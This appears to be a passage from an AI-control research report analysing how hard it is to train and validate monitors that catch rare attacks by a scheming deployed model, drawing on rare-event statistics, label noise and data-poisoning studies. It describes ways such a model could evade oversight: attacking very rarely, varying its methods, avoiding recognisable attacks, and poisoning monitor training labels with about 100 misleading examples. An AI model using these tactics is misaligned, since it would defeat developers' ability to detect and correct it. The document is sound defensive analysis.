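In batches, the median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution out of 15, and the best model passed on six. In independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed on none, and the other passed only on the weighted coin. Zhao and colleagues attribute the better batch results to models correcting themselves as they go. Copies of a deployed model that can't see one another's choices are in much the same position as models answering independent requests.

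The direction of a model's error matters for an attacker. The weighted coin should have come up 1 on 70% of tosses. In independent requests, five of the models were off by 32 percentage points, about the error of a model that always gives the likelier answer. Such a model would never carry out a rare attack.

Another test gives similar but less clear evidence. Six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of people in coats and were told to match the ethnic make-up of the United States. The smallest category should have made up 3.4% of the people. Four models never produced it, and the other two did so in at most 0.3% of their descriptions. But the next smallest category, with a target of 6.5%, made up 33.5% of GPT-4o's descriptions, so models can also produce an uncommon outcome far too often. These targets are all far above 1 in 100,000, so the results are weak evidence about rates that low.

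Newer models still have trouble matching a target probability distribution, but this weakness may not be hard to reduce. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that several 2026 models missed the target distributions when asked directly and came much closer with different prompting. It also cites earlier work in which models worked out the right mixed strategy for a game but then failed to randomize their moves to match it. A scheming model with the same problem might choose an attack rate and still fail to keep to it.

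In March 2026, however, *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* reported that some frontier models can keep an action to very low rates when asked. This is more relevant to rare attacks than the dice results, because it concerns rare actions. It also means that developers can't assume models lack this ability.

But these models were following instructions, so their ability to keep to a chosen low rate isn't evidence that they would be inclined to attack.

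Evidence of inclination has to come from situations in which nobody has asked the model to misbehave. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) developed ways to measure how prone models are to unsanctioned behaviour. They varied 12 features of the models' surroundings, six strategic and six not, and estimated how much each affected the behaviour. Such experiments could help distinguish a model that misbehaves when it has something to gain from one that is merely erratic, but only if the model misbehaves often enough for researchers to compare the rates. By the rule of three, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 actions under each set of conditions.

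## How few examples of attacks limit a trained monitor

A deployed model produces far more data than any audit, but even a large dataset may not be enough to train a good monitor if few of the records are attacks. In the running example, only 100 of 10 million records are attacks. According to statistical theory, what a simple monitor can learn from this dataset depends almost entirely on those 100 records.

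### Logistic regression

One of the simplest monitors is a *logistic regression*. It describes each action by a few numbers, called features, such as how many files the agent opened outside its task folder. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

- log-odds of an attack = *α* + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …
- probability of an attack = e^(log-odds) / (1 + e^(log-odds))

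The odds are the probability that the action is an attack divided by the probability that it isn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The constant *α* mostly reflects how common attacks are. In the running example, the odds for a typical action are about 1 to 100,000, so the log-odds are about −11.5. The weights *β* determine how much each feature changes the log-odds. If a feature has a weight of 1, each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Three extra units multiply the odds by about 20, but the chance of an attack is still only about 1 in 5,000.

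Training consists of finding the constant and the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

### Wang's theorem

With ordinary data, the error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that rare events behave differently. In Wang's setting, the events become rarer as the data set grows, although their number still keeps growing. If *n*₁ is the number of positives, then as the data grow

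√*n*₁ × (estimated weights − true weights) approaches a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

The error therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, and the total number of examples does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a monitor uses a single feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 among both attacks and harmless actions. The feature's weight then depends on the gap between its average among attacks and its average among harmless actions. The typical error in estimating that gap is √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀), where *n*₁ is the number of attacks and *n*₀ is the number of harmless actions. With 100 attacks and 9,999,900 harmless actions, the error is 0.1, and nearly all of it comes from the small number of attacks. The average among harmless actions is already known so precisely that another 10 million examples of them would leave the error at 0.1.

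Wang checked the theorem with simulated data in which the true weight was 1, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The last two columns of this table show typical errors calculated from Wang's results and compare them with the ordinary rule's predictions.

| Examples | Average number of positives | Typical error in the weight | Error if it shrank with all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
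| 10,000 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The dataset grew a thousandfold, but the number of positive examples grew only eightfold. The error fell by a factor of three, which is about what would be expected from eight times as many positive examples.

*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extended the result to more general models, including neural networks that satisfy certain smoothness conditions. The proof assumes that the model has the right form, but in one simulation where it did not, the error still seemed to depend on the number of positives.

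A more important assumption is that no feature turns a rare event into a likely one. Wang and colleagues give two examples. Phoning while driving makes a crash much more likely, but most drivers who do it still don't crash, so the theorem applies. COVID-19 infection was rare in the whole population but common among people who lived with an infected relative, so the theorem may not apply. Some attacks might resemble the COVID-19 case. An agent rarely has an innocent reason to copy its own weights to an outside server, so a monitor might learn to recognise this from one or two examples. But a scheming model would have good reason to avoid such easily recognised attacks.

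### What the running example provides

With only 0.1 attacks expected in the audit, it will usually provide no examples of attacks, and a logistic regression trained on its results would learn to give every action a near-zero probability of being an attack.

If the developer somehow found all 100 attacks in deployment, the typical error in a weight like the one in Wang's simulation would be about 0.1. Halving that error would take 400 attacks, which at the same attack rate would mean 40 million actions. If the developer found only 10 of the 100, the error would be about 0.3.

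These figures are for a single weight, and a useful monitor would probably need many. An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten positives per feature, which would mean at most ten features for 100 attacks. Later studies found the rule crude, and some methods can fit more features than it allows. But a developer who adds features to catch subtler attacks still has to estimate all the weights from the same 100 examples.

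### Dropping most of the negatives

Since the negatives add so little, the developer can discard most of them. Wang's procedure is

- keep every attack, and keep each harmless action with probability *π*₀
- train the logistic regression on this sample
- add ln(*π*₀) to the constant *α*, and leave the weights as they are

The last step is the log-odds correction. If the developer keeps 1 harmless action in 1,000, the sample has 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless actions, so the odds of an attack are 1,000 times too high. The correction adds ln(0.001), or about −6.9, to every log-odds score, which divides the odds by 1,000. If the uncorrected monitor gives an action a 99% probability of being an attack, the correction reduces the odds from 99 to 1 to 0.099 to 1, a probability of about 9%. A probability of 50% becomes 0.1%.

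The correction lowers every log-odds score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which actions look most suspicious. It matters when the developer reads a score as a probability, for example to decide whether an action is worth a reviewer's time.

By the formula for a single feature, cutting the negatives from 10 million to 10,000 raises the error only from 0.1000 to 0.1005. The error is 0.105 with 1,000 negatives and 0.141 with 100. Wang's simulations show the same pattern. In data with about 400 positives among 100,000 examples, keeping a tenth of the negatives was almost as good as keeping them all, but keeping only as many negatives as positives was clearly worse. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023) caution in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that extra negatives can still improve the estimates somewhat, even though they don't change how fast the error shrinks.

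Some negatives, or harmless examples, are more useful than others. Wang and colleagues give a negative a better chance of staying in the sample if a rough first model rates it as more likely to be positive, then correct each example's log-odds for its chance of selection. They tested this on more than 300 billion records of whether people clicked on advertisements. It beat random selection and worked best when the sample also included a fair number of easy negatives. For a monitor, the more useful negatives would be innocent actions that look odd.

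Another common remedy is to copy the positives until the two classes are closer in size. This adds no information, and Wang shows that it can make the estimates worse. If each positive appears a random number of times, twice on average, the variance of the estimates rises by 25%. Giving the rare class more weight in training is similar. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on very unbalanced safety data and found no consistent benefit.

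Discarding negatives saves storage and computing, but the developer still has to find the attacks first. A developer who discarded 99.9% of the records at random would lose about 99.9% of the attacks too. The negatives need hardly any checking, because a random batch of 10,000 actions seldom contains an attack and the developer can label the whole batch harmless with little risk. Almost all of the labelling effort should therefore go into finding attacks.

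### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that the developer nevertheless obtains a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In the running example it produces

- 100 × 0.9 = 90 true alerts
- 9,999,900 × 0.01 = about 100,000 false alerts

The monitor's precision is about 0.09%, or one real attack in every 1,100 alerts. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need about four years of full-time work to review them all and find the 90 real attacks. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since catching every attack would add only ten true alerts. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 90,000 false alerts.

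Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that produced a million log records a day, of which 20 came from break-ins. That is 2 in 100,000, twice the attack rate in the running example. Even if a detector caught every break-in record, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch a reasonable share of break-ins, and expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all.

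An operator does not have to act on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. But if the operator waits for a second or third alarm about the same model, a model that attacks very rarely may do its harm before a real alarm follows the first.

In the running example, half of the alerts would be for real attacks if the false positive rate were about 1 in 110,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless actions without a false positive to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. So a developer who leaves harmless actions out of the training set should keep them for setting the threshold. A stricter threshold also misses more attacks, and the developer needs known attacks to measure how many more.

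Published results for a working system are some way from such rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on *activation probes*, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. These probes are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, not attacks by the model itself. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold. The probe they selected still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in the test. At that rate, 10 million such prompts would produce 70,000 false alerts.

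Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the low-compute probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. A second check can greatly reduce false alerts. If a second monitor with the same 90% and 1% rates rechecked all the alerts in the running example, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 81 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones would remain, so about one alert in 13 would be real. Shared mistakes would reduce this benefit.

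### Testing the monitor

So far the 90% sensitivity has been an assumption. To measure it, the developer needs attacks that the monitor did not see in training, and these come from the same small supply.

Suppose the developer sets aside 10 known attacks and the monitor catches all 10. If its sensitivity is *s*, the chance of this is *s*¹⁰. Setting *s*¹⁰ = 0.05, as in the rule of three, gives *s* = 0.74. A perfect score on 10 attacks therefore shows only that the sensitivity is above about 74%, at 95% confidence, so the monitor could still be missing a quarter of all attacks.

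| Test result | Sensitivity it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | above 5% |
| 9 of 10 | above 61% |
| 10 of 10 | above 74% |
| 29 of 29 | above 90% |
| 59 of 59 | above 95% |
| 299 of 299 | above 99% |

To support the 90% catch rate in the example, the monitor has to catch 29 attacks out of 29, which is nearly a third of all the attacks in deployment. Supporting a 99% catch rate would take three times as many attacks as the deployment contains.

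The developer needs the same 100 attacks for both training and testing. Using 50 for each makes the error in the weights about 40% larger than training on all 100. The developer could instead divide the attacks into ten groups and train ten times, each time on nine of the groups, and test on the one left out. This uses every attack for both training and testing, but the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity is still based on only 100 attacks. If the monitor catches 90 of them, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 84%.

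Choosing between monitors uses up more examples of attacks. If one monitor catches 8 attacks out of 10 and another catches 9, the difference of one attack could easily be luck. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score will also tend to overestimate how good it is, and needs fresh attacks to measure its actual performance.

All these figures hold only if the test attacks resemble the rest, as with planted attacks in an audit, but attacks that someone has already noticed are probably easier to catch.

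### Starting from a pretrained model

A classifier that learns only from its training data has to learn what an attack looks like from a handful of examples. A pretrained language model has already learned from a great deal of text about sabotage, fraud and computer security. A developer can describe an attack in a prompt and ask the model whether a given action fits the description, which may require no labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with such a prompt. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests and flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. Gemini performed about as well as their trained probes on short prompts but was much more expensive to run.

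Probes also use what the language model learned in pretraining. The simplest kind of probe is a logistic regression whose features are the language model's activations. If the model already distinguishes honest from dishonest statements internally, the probe only has to find that distinction. Wang's theorem still applies, because it concerns how quickly the error shrinks, not how large it is at the start. But when the activations for attacks and harmless actions are far apart, even a rough estimate of the probe's weights may separate them.

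Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to recognise either spam emails or dishonest answers in MASK, the honesty test whose labels Smith and colleagues questioned. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK). They measured sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1% and the AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive above a random negative (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

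For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks. Sensitivity rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on MASK. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC almost disappeared. This fits the theory fairly well. By the formula for a single feature with 10 positives, increasing the negatives from 10 to 1,750 reduces the error from 0.45 to 0.32, and no number of further negatives would reduce it much below that.

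The results are encouraging, but Tyagi and Heimersheim are more cautious in their discussion than in their title. They point out that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex misbehaviour. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives reduced sensitivity by 3 points. They also chose the probes' settings without a separate validation set, because a developer with so few positives could not spare any for validation. A false positive rate of 1% produced 100,000 false alerts in the running example.

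The number of examples a probe needs seems to depend on how varied its target is. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive, and looked for the point where doubling the data stopped helping much. Probes for high-stakes situations reached that point with 110 to 170 conversations, and most of the probes for harmful replies needed 110 to 350. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

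The reason was that learning one way of failing to follow instructions helped the probe less with the others (an AUC of 0.80), whereas a probe that had learned one kind of high-stakes situation could recognise nearly all the others (0.98). The individual kinds of failure to follow instructions were not especially hard to learn. For a typical kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples of that kind gave the probe half of its eventual improvement, whichever of the three targets it was learning.

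A handful of examples may be enough to train a monitor if a scheming model's attacks are all alike, but if 100 attacks are of 50 unrelated kinds, the developer has only two examples of each. An attacker that understood this would vary its methods. Deciding when to stop training each of Checkervarty's probes took another 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations, so the probes required more data in total than the learning curves show.

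Probes can also learn from few examples to detect things other than misbehaviour. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe trained on 90 labelled examples predicted whether an agent needed to use a tool with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89, depending on the model. With 900 examples, the AUC was 0.89 to 0.96. But researchers can check whether an agent needs a tool, and the agent has no reason to hide it. A hidden aim may be harder to find in a model's activations, and Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether models represent deceptive intent in a detectable form.

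Even a probe trained on plenty of examples can fail when the inputs differ from those it was trained on. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those inside very long prompts. The probe they selected, which used a different design, missed only 3% of the long ones but 42% of the requests that another model had disguised as part of a story. They could find these weaknesses because they had known attacks of each kind. A developer who builds a monitor by prompting a model, with no examples of attacks, would still need 29 example attacks to show that it catches 90%.

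## How missed and misleading examples corrupt the training data

The calculations in the last section assumed that the developer's examples had the right labels. The records that a monitor learns from can go wrong in three ways:

- Reviewers miss some attacks, and the training program treats them as harmless examples.
- Reviewers look only at actions that an earlier monitor flagged, so the other actions have no labels at all.
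- The untrusted model, which produces every action in the records, chooses some of them to mislead the monitor.

Missed attacks and missing labels are a problem even when nobody is trying to corrupt the data, and statisticians have partial remedies for both. Misleading examples require an adversary, and in the worst case more data doesn't help against them.

### When 99.99% of the labels are right

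Suppose reviewers read all 10 million actions in the running example, catch 60 of the 100 attacks, and mislabel 1 in every 10,000 harmless actions.

| | Labelled as an attack | Labelled as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless actions | about 1,000 | about 9,998,900 |

About 99.99% of all the labels are correct, but only 60 of the 1,060 positive labels (about 6%) are. Among the examples labeled negative, one in 250,000 is a missed attack.

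Harmless actions mislabelled as attacks do a lot of damage. For example, a monitor might use a single feature that averages 1 among attacks and 0 among harmless actions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If 1,060 actions are labelled as attacks, but 1,000 of them are typical harmless actions, the feature averages only 0.057 across the 1,060. That is less than twice the typical error in estimating the average, which is √(1/1,060), or 0.031. With the 60 real attacks alone, the average would be nearly eight times its typical error. By this measure, the 1,060 labels give about as much information as three or four correctly labelled attacks. In practice, reviewers probably mislabel actions that look odd, in which case the monitor learns to recognise odd actions.

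False positives can be fixed quickly. At five minutes each, one person could recheck all 1,060 positive labels in a little over two weeks. If the second check cleared 95% of the harmless actions and kept all 60 attacks, more than half of the remaining positive labels would be right. Rereading the negatives to look for the 40 missed attacks, however, would take one person about 400 years.

The missed attacks also distort how the developer judges a monitor. A monitor that catches exactly the 60 recorded attacks appears to have a sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity is 60%. A better monitor that also catches the other 40 appears to have raised 40 extra false alarms.

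If the developer keeps the uncorrected labels and picks the rule that agrees with the most of them, a perfect monitor only narrowly beats a useless rule that calls every action harmless. The perfect monitor disagrees with 1,040 labels and the useless rule with 1,060. If the reviewers had caught 40 attacks instead of 60, those counts would be swapped, and the developer would pick the useless rule.

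### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

The developer can treat the other 10 million actions as unlabelled rather than harmless. *Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier on known positives and unlabelled examples, some of which may also be positive. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the missed positives do little harm if the labelled positives are a random selection of all the positives.

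Suppose that the recheck has removed the false alarms, and that reviewers catch every attack with the same probability *c*, whatever it looks like. An action then gets a positive label only if it is an attack and the reviewers catch it, so

- probability of a label = *c* × probability of an attack
- probability of an attack = probability of a label / *c*

A classifier trained to tell labelled actions from unlabelled ones estimates the probability that an action is labelled. Dividing this score by *c* gives the probability that the action is an attack. With *c* = 0.6, for example, an action that scores 0.3 has a 50% probability of being an attack. The correction divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The log-odds correction for discarded negatives also preserves the ranking.

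The developer still has to find *c*. One way is to average the scores of actions so blatant that they are certainly attacks, since their probability of being an attack is 1 and their average score is therefore *c*. But if even real attacks look only 10% likely to be attacks, their scores will average 0.06 instead of 0.6, and a developer who used 0.06 as *c* would make every probability ten times too high. Planted attacks are a safer way to measure *c*, provided they resemble real ones.

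The larger problem is that reviewers don't miss attacks at random. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that labelled examples may be the ones that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Suppose that 60 of the 100 attacks are crude and 40 are subtle, and that reviewers catch 55 of the crude ones and 5 of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate is still 60%, so the developer divides every score by 0.6:

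| | Real catch rate | Corrected score compared with the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks | 92% | 1.5 times too high |
| Subtle attacks | 12.5% | about a fifth of what it should be |

The ranking is now wrong too. A subtle action with a 50% probability of being an attack gets a corrected score of about 10%, and a crude one with a 10% probability gets about 15%. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores will look at the less likely attack first.

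*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposed a weaker assumption that lets the catch rate depend on some attributes of the example. If the developer knows the catch rate for each type of attack, each of the five subtle attacks can count as eight. This gives subtle attacks their proper weight in training, but the monitor still has only five examples of them to learn from.

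The labels alone can't provide these rates, because they show only the catch rate multiplied by the attack rate. If reviewers label one in a million actions of some type as an attack, they may be catching every attack of that type, or only 1% of attacks that are a hundred times as common. If they never catch attacks of some type, the data contains no labeled attacks of that type to scale up.

### Labels only for flagged actions

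Reading everything would take one person 400 years, so no developer is likely to do it. More often, an earlier monitor flags a small share of the actions and reviewers read only those, which creates the *selective labels* problem. Courts have the same problem when they try to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, because they find out only for the defendants they release.

Suppose the earlier monitor flagged 50,000 actions, and reviewers found 60 attacks among them. Every attack in the new training set is one the earlier monitor caught. If the developer tests the earlier monitor on this data, it will catch 100% of the attacks, whatever its real sensitivity. A new monitor trained on the data can learn to tell real attacks from the earlier monitor's false alarms, but it learns nothing about attacks the earlier monitor missed.

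The remedy is to review some unflagged actions at random. Unlike a court, which can hardly release people at random to improve its statistics, a developer can reread any action it has stored. A later section describes a developer that reviews unflagged traffic at random. If each unflagged action has a probability *q* of review, the expected number of attacks found is *q* times the number missed. Dividing the number found by *q* gives an estimate of the number missed that is right on average, however subtle the attacks are. Random selection also satisfies the assumption behind positive-unlabelled learning by design, because the selection does not depend on what an action looks like.

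This remedy is laborious when attacks are rare. If the earlier monitor missed 40 attacks, a random review of 300,000 actions would take 12 years of work and find 1.2 of them on average, with a 30% chance of finding none. If the review found none, there could still be about 100 missed attacks by the rule of three, so the earlier monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 38%.

The developer can do better by reviewing a larger share of suspicious actions than of others. If 30 of the 40 missed attacks are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged actions, reviewing one in ten of those actions would find about three attacks, each of which counts as ten. The calculation remains valid as long as the developer knows each action's chance of review and that chance is never zero. But the other 10 missed attacks would be as hard to find as before.

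Random review also corrects only the choice of which actions to read, so reviewers can still miss the subtle attacks among them.

### Random mistakes in labels

Learning theory can compare accidental mistakes with deliberate ones. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the field's standard framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this framework, a training program receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule. It should produce, with high probability, a rule that mislabels less than a fraction *ε* of new examples.

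When attacks are rare, *ε* has to be tiny. In the running example, a rule that calls every action harmless is wrong about only 1 action in 100,000, so a monitor is useful by this standard only if its error is lower than that.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why random mistakes are fairly benign. If each label has the same probability *η* (eta) of being flipped, then

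share of labels a rule disagrees with = *η* + (1 − 2*η*) × the rule's real error

If 30% of labels are flipped, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule with a real error of 10% disagrees with 34%. The better rule disagrees with fewer labels whenever the fraction flipped, *η*, is below one half, but detecting the difference takes more data. With 40% of labels flipped, the theorem Diochnos proves requires 25 times as many examples as with clean labels.

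This is less comforting for rare attacks, because the number of examples in the theorem is also proportional to 1/*ε*². For an error of 1 in 100,000, it is more than 20 billion. The theorem guarantees success with that many examples, but a training program may well need far fewer. Reviewers' mistakes also don't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because reviewers miss 40% of attacks in the worked case but mislabel only 0.01% of harmless actions.

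### The limit on malicious noise

Under *malicious noise*, each example has a probability *η* of falling into the hands of an adversary, who can replace both the action and its label. Kearns and Li proved that no training program can reach an error below *ε* for certain if *η* is *ε*/(1 + *ε*) or more. Diochnos gives a simple version of the proof, which goes as follows when applied to a monitor:

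- A share 1 − *ε* of actions are ordinary and known to be harmless. The other share, *ε*, are odd actions of a single type.
- Either all the odd actions are attacks or all of them are harmless. A monitor that is wrong about them has an error of *ε*, which is too high.
- Whenever the adversary gets control of an example, it substitutes an odd action with the wrong label.
- Odd actions with the right label therefore make up (1 − *η*) × *ε* of the data, and odd actions with the wrong label make up *η*.
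- These are equal when *η* = *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

At that noise rate, the odd actions appear equally often with each label, so the data look the same whether or not the odd actions are attacks. A program that usually gets the right answer in one case must therefore usually get the wrong answer in the other. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the labels remain evenly split. An adversary with a higher noise rate can get the same result by leaving some examples unchanged.

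The limit on *η* is 9.1% for an error below 10%, and almost exactly 1 in 100,000 for an error below 1 in 100,000.

### Why sources give different constants

Sources state this limit in different forms, which are rearrangements of the same equation. Some give the maximum noise rate for a target error *ε* as *ε*/(1 + *ε*), and others give the minimum error for a noise rate *η* as *η*/(1 − *η*).

Other differences come from what the monitor and the adversary are allowed to do. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that letting a rule randomize its answers can halve the error. In the proof above, a monitor that tossed a coin for each odd action would misclassify about half of them in either case, so its error would be *ε*/2.

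A stronger adversary increases the error. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare malicious noise with *nasty noise*, where the adversary sees the whole data set and then chooses which examples to corrupt. It can turn correctly labelled odd actions into wrongly labelled ones, so it has to corrupt only half of them to produce a tie. With 1% of the data corrupted, the best possible errors are

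| Type of noise | Rule with fixed answers | Rule that may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.01% | 0.51% |
| Nasty | 2% | 1.5% |
| Nasty, when the developer knows how common each input is | 2% | 1% |

The last row suggests a defence in which the developer learns how common each input is from a sample that needs no labels and that the adversary hasn't touched. In practice, fixed rules may also have the advantage that comes from answering at random. Blanc shows that they lose it only when a single input makes up a noticeable share of the data, and an agent's actions are rarely exact copies of one another.

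Neither malicious noise nor nasty noise exactly describes how a scheming AI model would corrupt the data. Under malicious noise, the adversary can corrupt only a randomly selected set of examples, whereas a scheming model would choose which ones to corrupt. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole data set, which a copy of a deployed model doesn't.

### How few corrupted examples could be enough

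By the same argument, about 100 corrupted examples could cancel out the 100 attacks in the running example. This figure is derived from the theory, not taken from a published result about monitors.

Suppose that all 100 attacks are changes of one unusual type to a settings file, and the adversary adds 100 more examples of these changes labelled as harmless. The training data then contain 100 such changes with each label, along with about 10 million ordinary actions. The data would be identical if the changes were harmless and the adversary had instead added the 100 examples labelled as attacks. Every training program therefore produces the same monitor in both cases, and no program can identify the correct labels more reliably than a random guess.

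The corrupted examples make up 0.001% of the data. If the adversary could relabel existing records instead of adding new ones, it would need to relabel only 50. The monitor could still be right about every other type of action, so its overall accuracy would look excellent.

The argument depends on worst-case assumptions:

- The adversary controls the labels as well as the actions.
- The attacks are all of one type, and no feature separates them from the corrupted examples.
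- The training program has no prior reason to think that this type of action is harmful or harmless.
- The developer has no example of this type with a label that is certain to be right.

All of these could fail in practice. A monitor built on a pretrained language model can already distinguish, to some extent, dangerous changes to a settings file from safe ones. One change that an engineer has traced to its consequences could break the tie. Most importantly, a scheming model writes its own actions but usually doesn't write the labels, so it would have to fool the reviewers about 100 times or do the labelling itself. Developers do use models to label data, and some models in the case studies described earlier mislabelled it.

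The number of examples would not be much of an obstacle, since the model produces all 10 million actions.

### The number of poisoned examples

Experiments also suggest that a small number of corrupted examples can be enough to change a language model's behaviour, even in a very large data set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could give models a *backdoor*, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

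The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked in models of every size with 250 or 500. They also fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller data set. In one set of these experiments, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor reached a success rate above 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the data set.

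| Training | Size of data set | Poisoned examples | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0035% |
| From scratch, 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 250 | 0.00016% |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% |

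The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varied between 20 and 90 when Souly and colleagues changed how strongly each fine-tuning example adjusted the model. Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of the correct behaviour brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. The researchers tested only simple behaviours, and they did not show that a backdoor planted in early training would survive the full safety training of a commercial model.

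The experiments also tested models that write text, not monitors. Many monitors are fine-tuned language models, so the fine-tuning results are probably the most relevant, and they used about as many poisoned examples as there are attacks in the running example. But a monitor's training data may include correctly labelled attacks that contradict the corrupted ones, while the clean data in the experiments contained little information about the trigger.

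### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a rule that may help explain these results. Suppose that even the most efficient training method needs *n* clean examples to classify a particular input correctly. They conjectured that no method can then tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, if *N*/*n* examples are poisoned, a random batch of *n* examples will contain one on average, so the batch will often have too few clean examples to learn from.

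Wang, Levine and Feizi proved this for several simplified tasks, including one in which each class is a round cloud of points. They assumed an adversary who knows what clean data look like and can both add and remove examples. The claim remains a conjecture for realistic tasks.

It may be consistent with the experiments, even though it implies that a larger training set can tolerate more poison, because *n* depends on the input. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model learns very little from more of it about how to respond when the trigger appears. If the number of relevant clean examples stays near zero as the data set grows, the amount of poison it can tolerate also stays near zero. This is an inference that neither paper makes. Souly and colleagues suggest instead that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of clean data. That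 can't be the whole explanation, because they also halved and doubled the data for their two smaller model sizes and found little difference.

For a monitor, the relevant clean examples are mostly attacks. In the running example, about one action in 100,000 is an attack. If a training program could learn from one attack, *n* would be 100,000 and the data set could tolerate about 100 poisoned examples, as in the derivation above. If the program needed ten attacks, *n* would be a million and the data set could tolerate about 10 poisoned examples. Adding harmless examples does not change these limits, as in the theorem on rare events.

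### Defences from learning theory

If the conjecture is right, a monitor that learns from fewer attacks can also withstand more poisoned examples. Deep Partition Aggregation is a defence that takes advantage of this. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets them vote. A poisoned example added to one part can change only one vote. If 101 classifiers vote 80 to 21 that an action is an attack, an adversary would have to corrupt at least 30 parts to reverse the result.

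Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this defence on two collections of images. They made the individual classifiers more data-efficient by also training them on altered copies of the images. This doubled the amount of poisoning that the vote could provably withstand on one collection and tripled it on the other, with no loss of accuracy. They conjecture that voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the individual classifiers are as data-efficient as possible.

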